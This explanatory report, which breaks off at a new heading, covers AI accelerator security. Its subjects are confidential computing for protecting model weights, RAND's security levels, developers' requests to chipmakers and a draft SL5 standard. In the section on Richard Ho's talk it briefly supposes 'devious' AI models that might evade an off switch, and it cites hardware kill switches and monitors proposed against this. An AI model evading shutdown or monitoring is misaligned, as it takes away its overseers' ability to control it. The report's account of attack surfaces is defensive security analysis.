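# What AI developers have asked of chip security, and whether chipmakers respond

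## Accelerator security, the buyers, and how long a chip takes to design

An AI accelerator is a chip for the heavy computation behind AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google and Amazon design their own. Accelerator security means the features of these chips and their firmware that stop outsiders from reading or altering what the chips process. Since 2024 several AI developers, among them OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have publicly asked for more of these features, so that chips can prove their identity, keep a model encrypted until it is used, and run it where the machine's operator cannot inspect it. Whether these requests change what chipmakers build depends on who buys the chips, who else wants the same features, and how early in the design process the requests arrive.

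Developers most want to protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why. Training is expensive (RAND cited a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4), but a thief who has the weights avoids that cost. The thief then needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated that running it costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

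### Where the weights lie exposed

The problem is nearly solved for stored files. A developer encrypts the file and keeps the key in a separate key-management system, so a stolen disk is useless to the thief. Practice can lag behind, though. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops.

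The weights are harder to protect once a server loads the model to answer a user, because the chip needs their actual values to multiply them by the user's input. Techniques for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes them as still too immature for models of this size. The weights therefore have to be decrypted somewhere.

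On an ordinary server, the host processor (CPU) decrypts the model's weights into its own memory before sending them to the GPU's memory over a connection called PCIe. When a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs each hold part of it and exchange partial results over a faster link, which Nvidia sells as NVLink.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists several parties that can see data in transit, including the hypervisor (the software that divides one server among several virtual machines), the host operating system, other tenants of the same server and anyone with physical access. When the GPU is not in confidential mode, host administrators can also freely read and change its memory over PCIe, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains. That paper cites two earlier studies that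 reconstructed deep-learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe traffic.

### The same path with confidential computing

Confidential computing sends the weights along the same route but prevents them from being read on the way. Its basic unit is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of hardware. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, even the operating system cannot read a TEE's memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed proof, called an attestation, of the code it runs. The weights then travel as follows on a server with an Nvidia GPU.

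1. The host CPU starts a confidential virtual machine. Intel's and AMD's processors encrypt its memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds.
2. The CPU and the GPU each sign a report on their hardware, firmware and settings, and a verifier compares both reports with known good values.
3. The virtual machine sends its attestation, with a freshly made public key inside, to the developer's key-management service. The service checks the attestation, encrypts the key to the weights with that public key and sends it back, so that only this virtual machine can use it.
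4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU, and leaves the result in an ordinary buffer that the host can see but not understand.
5. The GPU collects the data from the buffer and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

All of this depends on the hardware root of trust, the component that holds the secret used to produce the signatures. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports. A chain of five certificates, ending with Nvidia's own, lets the verifier confirm that the signature comes from a genuine chip. The developer no longer has to trust the server's operator, but it does have to trust Nvidia and the CPU maker.

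Gu and colleagues also tested how well confidential mode shuts out the host. They scanned the roughly four million register addresses through which a host can query an H100, an accelerator from Nvidia's Hopper generation. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, while 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia does not document what those fields contain, so the researchers could not say whether they matter.

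The link between GPUs needs its own protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a performance study of protected CPUs and GPUs, says that NVLink traffic between H100s is unencrypted, so a cautious user has to send it through the host instead. Nvidia says in a post on its developer site that servers of its later Blackwell generation encrypt NVLink traffic across up to eight GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* says Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's memory, a feature that Nvidia's post does not list.

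An attacker who breaks into the confidential virtual machine also gets past the GPU's protections, because the virtual machine holds the keys. Nvidia's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside.

### RAND's five security levels

How much of this a developer needs depends on who is trying to steal the weights. The usual yardstick is the scale in RAND's 2024 report, for which its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level names the attackers that a system can withstand:

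- **SL1:** amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks.
- **SL2:** professional but opportunistic attackers who make a moderate effort or pick no particular target.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, of the kind that the most capable countries can mount more than 100 times a year.
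- **SL5:** most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND asks only that a system could "plausibly be claimed" to stop these.

Confidential computing first appears in RAND's scale at SL4, with the qualification "when available". RAND's experts disagreed about much at the upper levels, but they overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next strategic step for protecting weights. In mid-2024, though, they considered it new and not ready for production. RAND judged SL5 unachievable at the time.

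No chip has a security level by itself. SL4 also calls for guards, staff checks, limits on how fast data can leave and four independent layers of security, so a developer could buy the best accelerators on the market and still be at SL2. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since adapted the scale from model weights to research ideas, which someone can leak in a short conversation.

### Who wants protection, and who buys the chips

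Four kinds of organisation have a stake in these features. The AI developer owns the weights and wants to hide them from whoever runs the server. The cloud company runs the server and wants to assure its customers that it cannot see what they run. The customer in a regulated industry, such as a bank, insurer or hospital, has to follow its sector's data laws and wants to keep its prompts and the model's answers private, perhaps from the developer too. The chip vendor designs the hardware the other three rely on.

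Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat keeping the user's data confidential and keeping the model confidential as separate goals, and a system can achieve one without the other. But both goals require almost the same hardware. The circuit that encrypts a hospital's prompt on its way to the GPU also encrypts the model's weights. A chip vendor could therefore build everything an AI developer asked for with only hospitals and banks in mind, so it is hard to tell how much influence the developer had.

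AI developers often rent accelerators from cloud companies instead of buying them. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. In the simplest arrangement, the cloud company supplies virtual machines, accelerators and storage, and the developer builds its service on top. The chip vendor's direct customer is then the cloud company, and the vendor learns what the developer wants second-hand unless the two also talk directly.

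Renting also limits a developer to the security features its cloud provider offers, even if the chip supports others. *Confidential LLM Inference* found in 2025 that only Microsoft's Azure and Google's cloud offered H100s with confidential computing in production, and that no cloud offered it on the newer B100.

### The design calendar

Designing a new accelerator begins with setting requirements for which workloads it should run, how fast and at what power. *AI Chips*, a guide from Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, describes how engineers then simulate different mixes of processing elements, memory and connections before committing to an architecture. Engineers must weigh an encryption engine against other uses of the chip's space at this stage. The phase ends with the architecture freeze, after which adding a major feature delays the chip.

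Detailed design follows. Synopsys' *Mastering AI Chip Complexity* describes how front-end engineers write and verify the chip's logic, and back-end engineers turn it into a physical layout and check its timing and power supply. The finished design then goes to the factory, a step called tape-out.

The first chips made from a design are for testing, and they usually reveal faults. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* says the first version rarely goes into production. Each correction delays volume production by months and needs new masks, the stencils that print the circuit. An advanced set costs tens of millions of dollars.

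Published figures for the whole process vary widely. Synopsys' *Neuchips Creates AI Accelerator Chip in 18 Months* says that one customer reached tape-out in 18 months and that such a chip often takes three to four years. Synopsys has an interest in making the usual figure look long. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports OpenAI's claim that it and the chip company Broadcom took nine months from initial design to tape-out on Jalapeño, an accelerator for running models. OpenAI presents that as the fastest such cycle in the industry, so it is a poor guide to how long other chips take.

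The figure used for design time determines whether a request made in mid-2024 came before or after design began on a chip that enters volume production at the end of 2026. Ignoring testing time, a cycle of three to four years means that design began between late 2022 and late 2023, so the request arrived six to eighteen months into the work. On a nine-month cycle, design began in spring 2026, and the request arrived nearly two years early. Including testing time would move both start dates back, making the request later relative to the design work. None of these figures dates the architecture freeze. Chipmakers do not usually announce it, so an outsider can only place it somewhere between the start of design and tape-out.

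The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) tells organisations to approach accelerator vendors during the architecture phase, because hardware security features take years to develop and have to be in the design before tape-out. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the AI companies.

That deadline applies only to changes in the silicon, and many improvements need none.

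| Change | Where it sits | Can it reach chips already in use? |
|---|---|---|
| A secret identity key | Fuses set at the factory | No |
| Encryption at full speed between GPUs | Circuits on the chip | No |
| Resistance to physical tampering | Chip and package | No |
| Fixes to the GPU's control firmware | Firmware that ships with the driver | Yes |
| Stricter attestation checks | The verifier's software | Yes |
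| Less slowdown in confidential mode | Mostly the software that runs the model | Yes |

Some weaknesses may be fixable without a new chip. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the content of commands between the driver and the GPU but leaves much of the accompanying metadata readable, and they recommended encrypting that too. Nvidia controls both the driver and the GPU's firmware, so it could probably make this change on existing chips. The slowdown from confidential computing is more clearly fixable, because Asad and Grunseid trace the worst of it on Blackwell to avoidable software settings. A developer that asks for faster confidential computing might see results within months, while one that asks for a new kind of isolation has to wait for another generation of chips.

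### When a request can have caused a feature

Pulling a feature forward means causing it to ship in an earlier chip generation than it otherwise would have. For example, a developer's request might lead Nvidia to ship a feature in 2028 that it had planned for 2030. If Nvidia had already planned the feature for 2028, the request did not pull it forward, even if the finished chip closely matches what the developer asked for.

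A request can have caused a hardware feature only if it meets two conditions:

1. It reached the vendor before the architecture freeze.
2. The vendor would not have built the feature anyway, at least not in that generation.

Checking the first condition is mostly a matter of comparing dates. Developers and chipmakers talk in private, so a vendor may have known about a request years before it became public. A public request made after the design freeze is not evidence of influence, but the developer may have made the same request privately before the freeze. For firmware and software, the deadline is the release of the update.

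The second condition is harder to check because it concerns a chip that nobody built. Earlier products, research prototypes, the vendor's stated plans and demand from other customers provide indirect evidence. Gu and colleagues trace designs for confidential computing on GPUs back to two academic systems, Graviton in 2018 and HIX in 2019, so the basic idea was known well before the developers' public requests of 2024. If orders from banks and governments would have been enough to get link encryption into a given chip generation, then an AI developer's request did not bring it forward, even if the developer asked in time and was right about what to build.

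## What OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have published

The date of a public request shows whether a chipmaker could have acted on it in time, and its wording shows whether it was specific enough for an engineer to build from. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published several such statements since May 2024, when Google DeepMind also named confidential computing in a safety policy. Nvidia was already selling GPUs with confidential computing by then, so none of these statements can explain why the feature first appeared.

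### OpenAI's post of May 2024

OpenAI's post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (3 May 2024) contains six proposals. The first, "trusted computing for AI accelerators", is about chips. The other five concern networks, data-centre operations, audits, the use of AI in cyber defence, and research.

OpenAI began with what makes weights different from other valuable secrets. The authorities that vouch for websites can keep their most important keys off the internet for good, and owners of cryptocurrency can keep theirs in offline wallets. Weights are useful only while they are online, answering users or undergoing further training. Small security chips can guard a key during use, but they perform only a few kinds of operation and could not run a large model. OpenAI therefore wanted the protection to extend from the host CPU to the accelerator, and it described three properties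 that GPUs could have:

- A GPU can prove by attestation that it is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it.
- The weights stay encrypted until the server loads them on the GPU, so that an attacker who breaks into the host or the storage system gets only unreadable data.
- Each GPU has its own cryptographic identity. A developer can then encrypt weights for one GPU or a chosen group, and a user's device can encrypt a prompt for the GPUs that will answer it.

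Attestation was already on sale. Jang writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an explainer on the technology and US export policy, that Nvidia shipped confidential computing with the H100 in July 2023 and made it generally available in 2024. The other two properties, if OpenAI meant them strictly, go further than the H100, because an H100 server still decrypts the weights in a virtual machine on the CPU first. If a developer could encrypt the weights for a particular GPU from the start, the CPU would never need to handle them unencrypted, and an attacker who broke into the virtual machine would gain much less. OpenAI did not say whether it wanted this, so a chip architect would have had to ask.

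OpenAI called confidential computing for GPUs "still nascent" and said that it would need more investment in hardware and software before large models could run on it at the necessary scale and speed. It noted that researchers had repeatedly found security flaws in the equivalent features of CPUs, and it expected GPUs to have flaws too. It gave no figure for an acceptable slowdown or for the number of GPUs in a group, and it set no standard for tamper resistance.

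The post sets requirements for cloud infrastructure but describes only possibilities for chips. It says that unauthorised cloud engineers and data-centre technicians "must" not be able to reach the weights and that the infrastructure "must" pass audits, while the passage on chips covers what the technology "can" or "could" make possible. OpenAI dealt directly with cloud companies and addressed them as a customer would, but it wrote about chips more as a research sponsor would. The post names no chipmaker and ends by inviting readers to apply for an OpenAI cybersecurity grant or a job.

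### Anthropic's way around the missing feature

In June 2025, Anthropic published the design guide it wrote with Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), an 18 June post about the system Anthropic was building for itself. Together they contain far more engineering detail than OpenAI's post, although most of it concerns software and cloud services.

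In the design guide, Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that an accelerator can either have its own TEE, which they call native support, or rely on a TEE on the CPU for protection, which they call bridging.

An accelerator with native support provides a TEE's isolation and attestation itself, and decrypts the data it receives. In the strictest version, the decryption key is available only inside the accelerator, which either generates the key or obtains it from a key-management service by proving what it is. The host passes along data it cannot read, so it needs no TEE. OpenAI's post seems to describe this arrangement. H100 servers use a looser version, with one TEE on the CPU and another on the accelerator.

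Bridging is for accelerators that lack these features. The CPU or the hypervisor prevents everything except the TEE from communicating with the accelerator. Alternatively, the designer can treat an entire virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE, but this also puts the operating system and its services inside the TEE, which gives an attacker more software to attack. Either way, the weights travel from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that bridging "is not airtight" and mention side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers data from by-products of the computation such as its timing. Bridging still requires the accelerator to isolate its memory and let the operator turn off debugging.

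Anthropic's system resembles bridging. The company explained that it uses several kinds of accelerator and that not all accelerators fully support confidential computing yet. According to Jang, it trains and runs its models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and, judging by public documentation, only Nvidia's appeared to have confidential computing on the chip. Anthropic's answer was a trusted loader, a small program that is the only one allowed to handle decrypted data.

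1. The loader starts in its own virtual machine, which the hypervisor separates from the rest of the server. A trusted platform module (TPM), a standard security component, measures each stage of the start-up and reports a hash, a short fingerprint of the result.
2. The encrypted weights arrive from storage. The loader does not yet have the key.
3. The loader presents the hash as its attestation. It shows that the loader is isolated as expected, that it is running code which Anthropic has reviewed and signed, and that debugging is off.
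4. A keyserver checks the attestation and releases the decryption key only if everything matches.
5. The loader decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerator.
6. When a user's prompt comes in, the loader decrypts it, runs the model on the accelerator and encrypts the answer before passing it back.

Most of Anthropic's inference software stays outside the loader, so engineers can change it often without affecting the system's security. That software uses the loader like an ordinary accelerator, except that the loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which checks that several engineers have reviewed the code. If the loader works correctly, an attacker who controls all the other software can send it requests but cannot extract the weights from it.

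The keyserver is an attractive target because it decides which loaders to trust. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the developer keeps its keys in the cloud company's key-management service, a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account could rewrite the access rules and decrypt the weights. If the keyserver still accepts a retired loader with a known flaw, an attacker can also run that loader, break into it and collect the key. For SL4 and SL5, they say the key service effectively has to run inside the TEE so that the keys never leave it. None of this requires a new chip, and a developer could put most of it in place without a vendor's help.

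#### What the loader leaves to others

The loader cannot keep out the cloud provider. Anthropic wanted the hardware to encrypt the loader's memory, which would protect it from a malicious hypervisor and some physical attacks, but said that the means of sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not yet well established. Until they were, it would rely on its cloud providers to secure their buildings and hypervisor software. Someone who controlled the hypervisor could therefore probably read the weights in the loader's memory. In June 2025, Anthropic's system did not meet the much stricter standard in the design guide it had just helped to write, which assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE.

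A cloud provider can offer other assurances in place of encrypted memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software underneath Amazon's virtual machines, which Amazon designed so that its own staff cannot get into customers' machines. Amazon repeats that promise in its service terms, and the security company NCC Group has reviewed the system. Unlike a chip's attestation, this contract and audit do not give customers a way to check the protection remotely.

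The design guide also leaves out the links between accelerators. Although it mentions NVLink and InfiniBand, a fast network for connecting servers, it treats the accelerator as a single device attached to a host, which is a large omission for models too big for one chip. OpenAI's post does not discuss these links either, though it mentions encrypting weights for groups of GPUs. Jang says that Nvidia announced Blackwell, the generation that encrypts the links, in March 2024, two months before OpenAI's post. Neither developer had asked for link encryption in these texts, though it was one of the clearest improvements from Hopper to Blackwell.

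#### The request to hardware designers

Anthropic addressed chipmakers only at the end of its post, where it wrote that hardware designers who had not yet done so "should consider incorporating confidential computing into their chips". It added that a hardware root of trust attached to the accelerator would greatly reduce how much of the system anyone has to trust. Its reference to designers who had already done so links to Nvidia's description of the H100, so the request must be meant for other designers. The ones that mattered most to Anthropic were Amazon and Google, though it named neither.

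A vendor could ignore this request without obvious consequences. The post also shows that Anthropic had found a way to use chips without the feature, which suggests that it would keep buying them. In Anthropic's defence, it had a service to run in 2025 and could not wait years for redesigned chips. It also stressed that its research was at an early stage and that it could not yet predict the resulting designs, which may be why it sent vendors a suggestion rather than a specification.

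### Later statements from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI returned to the subject in 2025 in *OpenAI for Countries*, a short statement of how it would secure its models in partner countries. Hosting models abroad gives a developer more data centres to secure and more people with access to worry about. OpenAI promised "hardware-backed security" but did not say what the hardware had to do. It also promised strong cryptography and a zero-trust architecture, in which no user or machine gets access merely for being inside the network.

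OpenAI was much firmer about who could access its models and where they could run. Nobody would get access to its models or information systems without its direct approval. It would also assess the risks before deploying each new model, and it said that some advanced models might be too risky for certain environments. OpenAI was in effect reserving the right to keep a model out of a data centre. If it withheld its best models from sites whose accelerators lacked attestation, cloud companies would have a commercial reason to demand the feature, which could put pressure on chipmakers. OpenAI does not make that link in the document.

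Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, had a different threat in mind when he spoke at the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara in September 2025. The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing* reports his argument that safety "has to be built into the hardware". Most safety work is in software, he said, and assumes that the hardware will behave and that people can always switch it off. He called AI models "really devious" and wanted to make sure of the off switch. His proposals included:

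- kill switches in the system that coordinates a cluster of chips;
- sensors in the silicon that detect unusual patterns of computation or memory use;
- secure enclaves (another name for TEEs) in CPUs and accelerators;
- trusted execution paths that enforce rules for the model's behaviour at the level of the chip.

OpenAI's 2024 post was about theft of the model, while Ho was talking about controlling the model itself. The two aims can conflict in a chip's design, because confidential computing turns off debugging tools and performance counters that can leak secrets, whereas Ho wanted constantly monitored hardware. An engineer might reconcile them by encrypting the monitoring data for an approved recipient, but would first need to know who that is. Anthropic had suggested a simpler way to get something similar, in which its loader would run the model only if a safety classifier, a program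 that screens requests for danger, had approved the request. Ho does not depend entirely on outside vendors, since OpenAI plans to begin deploying its own accelerator, Jalapeño, by the end of 2026.

Anthropic's case for chip security had become more urgent by June 2026, when its deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, gave a keynote at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026). In *The Permanent Defender Advantage has a Single Point of Failure*, Clinton (2026) argued that AI will soon find security holes in software before its makers release it, giving defenders a permanent advantage unless attackers get hold of the same model. He therefore called confidential computing "the control that protects the control" in the talk's abstract.

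The slides credit Trainium, TPU and Nvidia hardware with unspecified advances in confidential computing, and claim that every company in the industry now agrees the technology is important. According to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026), a trade-press account of the keynote, Clinton said that developers need TEEs and hardware-based assurances to deploy advanced models safely across varied data centres. "Need" is stronger than the "should consider" of a year earlier, but it comes from the reporter's paraphrase.

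Clinton cited Anthropic's estimate that openly downloadable models would catch up with the best private ones in cyber skills within seven to ten months, and he urged organisations to strengthen their defences before then. He did not present this as a deadline for chipmakers. Even OpenAI's nine-month design cycle for Jalapeño ended at tape-out, before testing and volume production, so only hardware that already existed could help within that period.

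### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The framework sets out how the company should strengthen its safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Jang quotes a line from its highest security level that calls for "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities". At that level, people would generally be unable to access the weights, even by working together.

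This request is unusually direct. It names both the chip and the feature, and it comes from a laboratory whose parent company designs the chip. Yet when Jang attended a workshop of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, in October 2025, a Google representative said that TPUs still did not support confidential computing and that more demand might get it onto the roadmap.

Seventeen months after the framework appeared, Google had not added the feature despite a written request from within the company, and her remark suggests it had no plans to. Two things weaken this conclusion. DeepMind may not have needed confidential TPUs yet, because the framework reserved them for its highest security level. A company representative at a workshop also may not know about unannounced chips or be free to discuss them. Her remark still suggests that Google would respond to demand but had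 not seen enough of it.

Google DeepMind has since revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* several times, releasing version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by frontierrisk, praises a stricter standard called "Security Level 2+". If that name follows RAND's scale, the standard is well below SL4, the lowest level at which RAND calls for confidential computing.

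Other large technology companies speak about the subject mainly as sellers. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, gave a keynote at the Confidential Computing Summit about how Microsoft had turned confidential computing from research into cloud services. Google Cloud says it hosts Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing AI requests privately, on Nvidia Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing and Intel processors with protected virtual machines. It says these technologies help the service meet "stringent requirements" for data protection and privacy.

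Apple's case looks more like a real customer requirement than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has published, because a supplier had to meet it. But the supplier was a cloud company, and it used security features that Nvidia and Intel had already built. A demanding customer can increase sales of confidential computing this way without changing any chip's design. The customer could still influence the next generation of chips if the chipmaker notices which features helped win the business.

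Meta appears to use the technology too. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says that Apple, Google and Meta all run systems that hide users' data from the companies hosting them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI but not Mistral. A company can have such a policy without having asked for particular chip features. It remains unclear what Meta, xAI and Mistral want from accelerators. They are absent from the comparison below, but they may still have made requests.

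In July 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held a two-day workshop on the security of AI data centres, and its agenda lists no speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI or Mistral. The agenda includes a talk on TEEs for AI by two speakers from the server maker HPE, one on confidential computing in memory chips by a speaker from Qualcomm, and a session on standards with speakers from RAND and the SL5 Task Force. Amazon's cloud division also sent a speaker.

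A standards body is a natural place to ask every vendor for features at once, so this was a missed opportunity to ask publicly. But the agenda does not show who was in the audience or who spoke in the breakout sessions. The AI companies' security staff on the SL5 Task Force may also have preferred to have the task force speak for them.

### Requirements or wishes

A company setting a requirement for a supplier normally says what the product must do, when it must be ready and what happens if it is not. The table compares the public statements on those points.

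| Statement | Feature | Precision | Deadline | Chip vendor named | Willingness to pay or refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Attestation, weights encrypted until loading, an identity for each GPU | Describes properties, gives no specification | None | None | Offers research grants, no purchase terms |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Confidential computing on TPUs | Names the chip and the general feature | Tied to its highest security level | Google itself | Not a purchase from an outside vendor |
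| Anthropic, June 2025 | Confidential computing and a hardware root of trust | Detailed system design, brief request to chipmakers | None | Nvidia, only as having done it already | None stated |
| OpenAI for partner countries, 2025 | "Hardware-backed security" | No chip feature | None | None | May keep models out of some environments |
| The Next Platform on Ho's talk, September 2025 | Enclaves, sensors, kill switches, trusted execution paths | Names functions, gives no specification | None reported | None reported | None reported |
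| Clinton, June 2026 | Confidential computing in general | No feature list | None for chips | Trainium, TPU and Nvidia, for advances already made | None stated |

None of the six texts combines a testable specification with a date and a consequence for missing it, so as published they are wishes rather than requirements. DeepMind came closest to a requirement by making a named feature part of a security level it had set for itself. The most detailed text, by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, is a guide to building a confidential system from whatever hardware is available. An engineer could learn from it what native support involves, but not how fast the encryption has to be, how many chips it has to cover or how much physical tampering it has to withstand.

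These publications also contain no offer to pay more for a secure chip, to accept a slower one or to stop buying chips without the feature. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, an account of how it buys computing power, OpenAI says it directs demand toward "the strongest performance per dollar" and uses premium systems where capability matters most. By that measure, an encryption engine that takes up space on the chip is a disadvantage, unless the buyer counts security as part of performance. OpenAI's buying policy gives vendors a clearer commercial incentive than its post on secure infrastructure does.

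The closest thing to a deadline comes from the SL5 Task Force, a group of roughly 40 people from across the industry. According to *Security*, the May 2025 talk on data centres and model weights, the task force wanted US laboratories to have the option of SL5 protection within three years, or by about mid-2028. No laboratory has committed to this goal in these statements.

AI developers have good reason not to publish how much they would pay for chip security, because doing so would weaken their negotiating position. They also write for customers, regulators and potential recruits, not just suppliers. These reasons are less convincing for technical specifications, because publishing one would let several vendors work toward the same target and help smaller buyers ask for the same thing. The SL5 Task Force has done this with its draft standard.

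### What developers may have asked for in private

Chipmakers usually discuss future products with large customers under non-disclosure agreements. If OpenAI had given Nvidia a detailed list of security features in 2023, with quantities and prices, the public might never have learned of it. The agreement could also have covered Nvidia's reply, including a refusal.

OpenAI seems to have a list of hardware security requirements in some form. Its job advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* says the successful candidate will work with internal and external partners to match new hardware to OpenAI's "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". OpenAI's public post, by contrast, only suggests properties that GPUs could have. The advertisement does not say what the requirements are, whether the partners include chipmakers, or whether any of them has agreed to anything.

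Requests can also reach chipmakers through governments. *OpenAI for Countries* links to OpenAI's submission to the White House on the US AI Action Plan, and says the company is working with the officials responsible for export controls. If a government made a security feature a condition for exporting chips, the chipmaker would be responding to a rule whose origin might be hard to trace.

Because of this secrecy, the late date of OpenAI's post is only weak evidence that the company had no influence. OpenAI may have made an earlier private request, but that possibility is not evidence of influence, since such a request could have been vague, late or unsuccessful. Anthropic's June 2025 appeal hints that any earlier private requests had been unsuccessful. If Amazon and Google had already promised to add confidential computing to their chips, Anthropic would have had less reason to publicly ask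 hardware designers to consider it, although it might have done so anyway to keep a promise confidential.

The public record can miss customers' requests to chipmakers. Jang learned at the October 2025 workshop that Nvidia had begun researching confidential computing for GPUs six years earlier because a single customer asked for it. The request therefore dates to about 2019, well before OpenAI's post and early enough to have shaped the H100. Jang does not identify the customer.

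## What security experts have specified for the labs

Security researchers have described the accelerator they want in more detail than OpenAI or Anthropic has. RAND published a benchmark in 2024, the SL5 Task Force published a draft standard in 2026, and a think tank has interviewed experts about AI data-centre security. None of these groups is a large buyer of accelerators, so chipmakers can ignore their specifications without losing sales unless a developer, a cloud company or a government writes them into a contract.

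### RAND's benchmark

RAND interviewed 32 people for its 2024 report. Eight were senior security staff at leading AI companies, and six held other senior posts there. The rest were six government security specialists, six experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had once worked at leading AI companies, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND did not list chipmakers as a separate category, although some of the security industry experts may have worked for one.

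The researchers compiled 38 ways to steal weights, and the experts estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which attackers scored above 1 for the attack it stops. For example, a defence against an attack that only intelligence agencies can carry out first appears at SL4. RAND adjusted the results in further rounds of consultation.

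The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed far more about side channels, physical break-ins, supply-chain tampering and attacks by the most capable states. Chip features mostly defend against this second group, so RAND's evidence is weakest on the threats most relevant to chip design.

RAND makes few requests for accelerators. At SL4, it calls for confidential computing "when available", hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight store, specialised hardware for all external interfaces, and hardware protection for the monitoring logs. RAND's levels are cumulative, so a system at SL5 needs all of this too.

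SL4 also requires source-code audits of the hardware in a company's devices. RAND lists this measure under the wider network, so it may not cover accelerators. If it does, few accelerators would have passed in 2024. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND report, said in a podcast interview that GPU firmware usually goes unaudited, unlike much other firmware (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). He blamed the industry's rush to market.

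The words "when available" leave the supply of secure chips to the vendors. RAND wrote its measures for AI companies to carry out and described them as guidance, not a standard. A chip architect would learn from the benchmark which technology the experts wanted, but not how it should work.

### What the SL5 draft requires of an accelerator

Thiergart and colleagues supply much of that detail in a draft that adds requirements to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare. They assume an attacker with the strength of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. The draft is mainly for companies whose models can almost do AI research without human help. Such a company would keep those models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world.

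The draft has seven main requirements for the accelerators in these enclaves. The codes refer to NIST's catalogue.

| Requirement | What the accelerator has to do | Attack it counters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and attestation (IA-3) | Prove its identity and firmware to remote parties and to other accelerators, without relying on the host | Someone substitutes a fake or altered chip |
| Key storage (SC-28(3)) | Keep its keys in a dedicated secure element that the host cannot read | A compromised host steals the keys |
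| Memory isolation (SC-49) | Block the host from sensitive memory, under the accelerator's own control | An administrator copies the weights |
| Interconnect encryption (SC-8(1)) | Encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators | Someone taps the link between chips |
| Verified start-up and firmware (SI-7(9), SI-7(10)) | Check its own start-up and reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed | An attacker replaces the firmware and turns off the other protections |
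| Code authentication (SI-7(15)) | Run only signed programs, down to the individual operations of a workload | A compromised host runs a program that leaks data |
| Tamper protection (SR-9, SR-9(1)) | Protect the compute cores and memory as well as the keys | Someone opens the chip or alters it in the factory |

The accelerator must also block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting incoming data, and finish encrypting the results before restoring access. Otherwise the host could read the data while it is unencrypted.

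Some of these specifications go beyond current products. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control memory isolation and code verification, and they note that Nvidia's Blackwell relies on a TEE on the CPU for both. They cite a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, as evidence that an accelerator can isolate its own memory without trusting the CPU.

#### Lead times and the 2028/2029 goal

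The draft warns that such features take "years" to develop but does not give a lead time for each requirement. It adds that buyers who miss the architecture phase cannot influence a product plan afterwards.

The task force's target is 2028 or 2029, according to the draft. On Synopsys' three-to-four-year cycle, a chip begun when the draft appeared in March 2026 would be ready between March 2029 and March 2030. Chips with the required features would therefore miss most of the target period unless vendors were already planning those features. Vendors may have heard about the requirements earlier, because the task force has been working since March 2025. The task force lists whether suitable accelerators will be available in time as an open question.

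### From a wish to a test

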